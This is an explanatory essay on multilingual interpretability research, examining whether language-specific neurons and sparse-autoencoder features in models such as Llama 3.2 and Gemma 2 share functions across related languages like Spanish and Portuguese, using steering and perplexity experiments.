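A neuron can fire on half of all Spanish tokens and half of all Portuguese tokens and still have a different function in each language, so firing rates can't show whether its function is shared. To find out, researchers have to look at what the neuron represents, or change its value and see how the model's output changes in each language. Most published experiments change all of one language's units at once, so they give better evidence of how far two languages depend on the same set of units than of what any single unit does.

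### How one neuron can have two functions

A neuron adds the same vector to its layer's output in every language, so a shared neuron might seem bound to have the same effect everywhere. But the effect also depends on which other neurons fire with it. Suppose that later layers treat the direction *p* as "plural" and the direction *q* as "past tense", and that three neurons add these vectors:

A: *p* + *q*

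B: *p* − *q*

C: *q* − *p*

If A and B both fire with the value 1, the sum is 2*p*, which means only "plural". If A and C do, the sum is 2*q*, which means only "past tense". A model could use A and B for Spanish plurals, and A and C for the Portuguese past tense. Neuron A would then count as shared, although it helps mark number in one language and tense in the other.

A good SAE would separate the two functions into one feature for *p*, active in Spanish, and another for *q*, active in Portuguese, and neither would count as shared. Shared SAE features are therefore somewhat better evidence of a common function than shared neurons are.

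### Features shared by several languages

Andrylie and colleagues found such features with SAE-LAPE, which adapts LAPE to units that are active much less often. The 95th percentile of firing rates is about 50% for neurons but only 0.07% for SAE features, so as a threshold it would exclude almost nothing. They instead kept features active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the text examples in at least one language. They then assigned each feature to every language in which its firing rate is at least half its highest rate.

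For example, a feature that is active on 30% of Spanish tokens, 18% of Portuguese and 12% of French would count as shared by Spanish and Portuguese. If its Portuguese rate were 14%, it would count as Spanish only.

Of about 2.1 million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 qualified for a single language and 503 for two or more. Features shared by two to eight languages are mostly in the middle to late layers, as are those for a single language, while features shared by nine to fifteen are mostly in the early to middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues think this supports a common view of these models, in which the early layers convert text into a form that depends less on the language and the late layers convert it back. A feature shared only by the Romance languages would be in the two-to-eight group, so it would probably be in the middle to late layers, where the model prepares particular words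 in a particular language.

The rule excludes many of the features that would be most informative about grammar. A feature for the subjunctive, for example, would be active on far fewer than 10% of tokens and inactive throughout many sentences. The 503 shared features must all respond to something that occurs in nearly every sentence of some language.

Andrylie and colleagues report particularly high overlap among the shared features of the Romance languages, and describe English as closest to German. Their calculation leaves out the 540 features that each belong to only one language, which makes the overlaps higher. If Spanish and Portuguese each had 60 shared features, 50 of them in common, the Jaccard overlap would be 50 / 70, or 71%. Adding 20 single-language features to each set would lower it to 50 / 110, or 45%. Some of the 50 might also be active in all 15 languages, so they wouldn't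 be evidence of a similarity specific to Romance languages.

GPT-4.1 described the 540 single-language features but not the 503 shared ones, so little is known about what the shared features respond to. According to a few of the descriptions, some Italian features in layers 2 to 4 also respond to patterns common in Romance or other European languages, and some Bulgarian features in layers 3 to 9 also respond to patterns that other Slavic languages share.

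The descriptions probably miss other cases. When a language model used them to predict which new sentences would activate a feature, 87% of its picks were correct, but it found only 62% of the sentences that activated the feature. Andrylie and colleagues explain that the descriptions reflect the strongest examples and miss weaker ones. If a Spanish feature responds more weakly to Portuguese, its description may not mention Portuguese.

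### Which words a feature promotes

A feature's effect on the output is another clue to its function. Andrylie and colleagues multiplied each feature's direction *d* by *W*U, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest values in *W*U*d* are those whose scores the feature would raise most if later layers left its direction unchanged.

In layer 13, one feature classified as French-only promotes *le*, *les* and *la*, and another classified as Italian-only promotes *le*, *la*, *lo* and *les*. Both also promote the Cyrillic letter *л*, which stands for the sound *l*. Both features seem to promote definite articles, but a count of shared features would not include them. French and Italian may therefore have more in common in this model than that count suggests. It is also possible that the model uses a single direction for articles and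 that the SAE split it in two.

A German feature in layer 14 promotes *und* ("and"), *oder* ("or") and the abbreviation *bzw*. It also promotes Swedish *och*, Danish and Norwegian *og*, and *e*, which is "and" in Italian and Portuguese. These words have little in common in spelling, so the feature probably represents something close to the meaning "and". It counts as German only, but the sample had no Swedish, Danish or Norwegian text, where it might be just as active.

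A feature can also be active in two languages because of the topic. One Russian feature in layer 10 responds to names. In a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girya, it was active on her name in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The feature evidently does not depend on Cyrillic, but we cannot infer from its activity on the Latin version whether German and Russian share grammar.

### An SAE trained without Portuguese

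An SAE can make two languages look more alike than they are if it was trained on only one of them. The SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B were trained on a sample of RedPajama-V2, a large web collection. Of the documents in the sample, 74.0% are English, 8.3% German, 7.2% Spanish, 6.8% French and 3.7% Italian. According to its language labels, the sample has no Portuguese, Russian, Bulgarian or Hindi documents.

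Suppose the model represents plurals by a direction *p* in Spanish and a slightly different direction *p*′ in Portuguese. An SAE that has learned only *p* will use it to reconstruct Portuguese plurals too, because it has no closer feature. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, *p* accounts for 81% of the squared length of *p*′, and the other 19% becomes reconstruction error. The feature would count as shared even though the model represents plurals differently in the two languages.

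This problem may affect Spanish and Portuguese more than most pairs, since Portuguese is the closest to Spanish of the 14 other languages in the study. But Portuguese also has features of its own, including one for "Brazil" in layer 7. The SAEs could have learned these from mentions of Brazil in other languages, or from mislabeled Portuguese pages.

The training data also affect the number of single-language features. Surprisingly, the five languages in the RedPajama sample have fewer than the other ten. German, one of the five, has 13, while Russian has 26. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be more fine-grained, so fewer of them are active often enough to be counted. The same could be true of Spanish, in which case the comparison with Portuguese is between narrow Spanish features and broader Portuguese ones.

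One check would be to measure how well the SAEs reconstruct Portuguese activations. If the error were much larger than for Spanish, the shared features would be weak evidence about the model. This check would matter even more for the SAEs that the same study used for Gemma 2, because they were trained mainly on English.

### Changing one language's features

Andrylie and colleagues also tested what happens to other languages when they change the features of one. For each feature of a language, they added

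*αz*max*d*

to the output of the feed-forward layer at every token, where *z*max is the feature's highest value in their texts. A positive *α* raises the feature and a negative one suppresses it. This differs from ordinary ablation, because suppression subtracts the same amount even where the feature is inactive.

The table shows how much perplexity rose in Llama 3.2 1B with *α* = ±0.1. The model's perplexity without any change was 25.2 for Spanish, 28.3 for Portuguese, 21.4 for Bulgarian, 20.8 for Russian and 24.0 for German, which serves as a comparison.

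| Features changed | Change | Same language | Relative | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Suppressed | +18.5 | Portuguese +6.8 | +0.6 |
| Portuguese | Suppressed | +484.0 | Spanish +5.1 | +3.4 |
| Bulgarian | Suppressed | +20.0 | Russian +0.9 | +1.6 |
| Russian | Suppressed | +1.0 | Bulgarian +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Spanish | Raised | −0.7 | Portuguese +7.6 | +2.0 |
| Portuguese | Raised | −0.6 | Spanish +322.5 | +6.7 |
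| Bulgarian | Raised | −1.8 | Russian +7.2 | +2.4 |
| Russian | Raised | +0.4 | Bulgarian +4.6 | +1.5 |

Suppressing the Spanish features raised Portuguese perplexity by 24%. Apart from Spanish, no other language's perplexity rose by more than about 6%. These features are classed as specific to Spanish, but they evidently matter for Portuguese too.

The effect in the other direction is less clear. Suppressing the Portuguese features raised perplexity by 20% in Spanish, but also by 20% in Vietnamese and 22% in Bulgarian. This looks like general damage to the model rather than a special connection with Spanish.

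In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing the Russian features raised perplexity by 10.4 in Bulgarian, but by only 3.2 in Russian and 4.0 or less in every other language. These features therefore seem to matter at least as much for Bulgarian as for Russian, though this could be because the two languages share a script.

Raising a language's features often increases perplexity most in related languages. Raising the Portuguese features increased Spanish perplexity to almost 14 times its normal level, but English perplexity by only 13%. Raising the Italian features added 201.8 to the perplexity of French, 113.8 to Spanish and 94.2 to Portuguese, but no more than 21 to any other language. Raising the Portuguese features also tripled the perplexity of Turkish, so relatedness doesn't explain every increase.

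Raising one language's features harms a related language even though the two share so much, perhaps because these features help the model choose between them. In a Spanish sentence about politics, a push towards Portuguese could lead the model to expect *fala* where the text has *habla*. An English sentence makes a Portuguese continuation much less likely, so the same push has less effect. The selection also favours such features, because it leaves out those that Spanish and Portuguese share.

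When Andrylie and colleagues changed LAPE neurons instead of SAE features, the effects on related languages were much smaller. Raising the Spanish neurons added only 0.2 to Portuguese perplexity, and raising the Portuguese neurons added 2.1 to Spanish perplexity. One reason may be that the sets of neurons, unlike the sets of features, can include units that both languages use.

The most direct test would change only the features that Spanish and Portuguese share. Andrylie and colleagues tested shared features, but only those active in all 15 languages. Suppressing these with *α* = −0.4 raised perplexity by 11% in Spanish and 13% in Portuguese. The model relies on these features in both languages, but similar increases in perplexity do not show that the features have the same function in both.

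### Malay neurons in Indonesian and English sentences

In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, raising the Malay neurons shifted the three small models towards the Malay answer in 48%, 57% and 86% of Indonesian sentences. By comparison, raising the same neurons did so in 98%, 97% and 99% of English sentences, where the alternative was the English answer.

The Malay neurons thus favour Malay over English almost every time, but in two of the models they hardly favour it over Indonesian. They probably raise the probability of Malay and Indonesian answers about equally. Identical words can't explain this, since the test excluded questions where any two languages share the same answer, such as *Jerman* ("Germany").

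The third model, SeaLLMs-v3, has Malay neurons that appear to separate the two languages, but only when strongly activated. Its score was 86% with each neuron set to its highest average value in any Malay sentence, but only 53% with the median value. For most other languages, the choice made little difference. Despite the lower score, SeaLLMs-v3 may still be able to distinguish Malay from Indonesian.

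All the scores are multiples of 1/185, which suggests that the test had 185 questions. A score near 50% would then have a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 185) ≈ 3.7

percentage points, so neither 48% nor 57% is clearly different from chance.

The same study tested whether a language's neurons help a model translate into a related language. It asked Qwen2.5 0.5B to translate English sentences "into the target language" without naming that language. Raising the activations of the Malay neurons improved the BLEU score for Indonesian, and raising those of the Indonesian neurons improved the score for Malay. The French and Italian neurons improved the score for Portuguese.

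These gains are weak evidence that the neurons have the same function in each language. Without any intervention, the model scored only 0.65 for Indonesian and 0.61 for Portuguese on a scale up to 100, presumably because it rarely wrote in the right language. If the Malay neurons made the model write Malay, the Indonesian score would rise even if they did nothing to help it write Indonesian, because Malay text would match an Indonesian reference better than English text would.

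Measuring perplexity avoids this problem because the text is fixed. In Gemma 2 9B, adding a language's typical activity to its own neurons modestly lowered perplexity in most languages. Malay and Indonesian share many neurons, but adding Indonesian activity did not lower perplexity for Malay, and adding Malay activity did not lower it for Indonesian.

### Do a language's neurons help its relatives?

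Gurgurov and colleagues found more support for a common function. In their 21-language study, they took one language's neurons and added to each its average value in that language, leaving other neurons unchanged. They tested the models on translation, question answering, reading comprehension and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Activating one Romance language's neurons consistently improved performance in other Romance languages on all four tasks, and the same was true of the Germanic languages.

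Using average values is a gentler intervention than using maximum values, which may partly explain why related languages benefited here. Task scores can also improve for reasons that perplexity doesn't measure, such as the model following the instructions more reliably.

But some Romance and Germanic languages also benefited from the neurons of two unrelated languages, Chinese and Tibetan. Gurgurov and colleagues think this happens because Chinese and Tibetan have so many neurons that some overlap with the Romance and Germanic ones. The 5% setting used for much of this testing makes such overlaps more likely.

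Hindi and Urdu scores improved with extra activity in the neurons of nearly any language. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that these neurons may have several functions. Another possible explanation is that extra activity of almost any kind made the model more likely to choose one of the options, which would raise its score whatever the neurons do for Hindi or Urdu. Normally, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 28.9% of the Hindi inference questions and 13.0% of the Urdu ones correctly. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%, so many of its outputs were probably not valid answers.

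### When the output changes language

Gurgurov and colleagues also tried to change the language Llama-3.1-8B answers in. They asked it six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each of the 21 languages. At the 5% setting, adding activity to the target language's neurons produced an answer in that language 43.3% of the time. Also switching off the neurons for the question's language raised this to 55.4%.

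An automatic classifier, fastText, labelled the language of each answer, which is a problem for closely related languages. *Jeg er fra Norge* ("I am from Norway") is correct in both Danish and Norwegian, so no classifier could determine which one the model had produced. Such an answer could count as a success or a failure, depending on the target. Any figure for steering between Czech and Slovak would be even less reliable, since fastText missed most of the difficult Slovak sentences in the CHALIS collection.

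Spanish and Portuguese should cause fewer errors. When Andrylie and colleagues ran fastText on WiLI-2018, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, it labelled 93.6% of the Portuguese texts correctly, and 99.6% of the texts it labelled Spanish were Spanish. Accuracy would probably be lower on answers to simple questions, which are usually much shorter than a paragraph. The Malay experiment avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of two known answers and needs no classifier.

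In another experiment, Gurgurov and colleagues gave 70 English questions to Llama-3.1-8B and switched off its neurons for one major language after another. Without the English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When they switched off the French neurons as well, it answered mostly in Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic.

If the model moved to the closest available relative, it should have switched from English to German or Dutch, and from French to Italian or Spanish. Shared neurons could still explain the result. Some neurons on the French list are probably also Spanish and Italian neurons, so switching them off would weaken those languages too and leave Russian intact. The order could equally depend on how much text the model has seen in each language, and it was slightly different in Mistral-Nemo.

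Gurgurov and colleagues also used a stronger intervention than is usual for switching neurons off. Setting the neurons to zero did not have the desired effect, so they used −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. A negative value removes a neuron's contribution and adds its opposite, which could suppress a related language even if that language does not normally use the neuron.

### Opposite results for Hindi

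When Verma and colleagues set Hindi neurons in Llama-3-8B to their average values on English text, perplexity on Hindi rose to 7.74 times its normal level. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same kind of intervention lowered perplexity to 0.31 times its normal level, so the text became much easier to predict.

The neurons clearly matter in both models, but in the small one their usual values seem to make Hindi harder to predict. Selecting neurons by firing rate doesn't separate those that help from those that hinder, so two models with equally many Hindi neurons may use them differently. The experiment also compares Hindi only with English, so whether the same replacement would help or harm related languages such as Marathi or Nepali remains untested.

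### How sharing develops

Neurons that represent the same concept in several languages seem to develop gradually during training. Riemenschneider and Frank tracked their concept neurons in copies of BLOOM saved during training. Early on, the neurons that best indicated a concept tended to differ between languages. Later, these sets of neurons became more alike, and some neurons became increasingly reliable indicators of the same concept in several languages. Riemenschneider and Frank interpret this as compression, in which a model first represents each language separately and then replaces those representations with shared ones.

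This is better evidence of a common function than overlap under LAPE, because a neuron counts only if it indicates the same concept in each language. It still doesn't show that the model uses the neuron in the same way. Not every kind of sharing seems to increase steadily either, since the overlap that Wang and colleagues measured for grammatical categories varied a great deal between BLOOM checkpoints.

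Newer models may also share more than older ones. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compared successive generations of models. It divided neurons that respond consistently to particular languages into shared neurons, which are active in several languages, and exclusive neurons, which are active in only one. In later generations, shared neurons made up a larger proportion and switching them off harmed performance more, while exclusive neurons became less important. Generations differ in training data, size and design, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the change.

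Spanish and Portuguese also won't necessarily have a higher overlap under LAPE in newer models. If a neuron that once served only the Romance languages comes to serve all languages equally, LAPE will discard it. The measured overlap between Spanish and Portuguese could then fall even though the two languages share more of the model than before.
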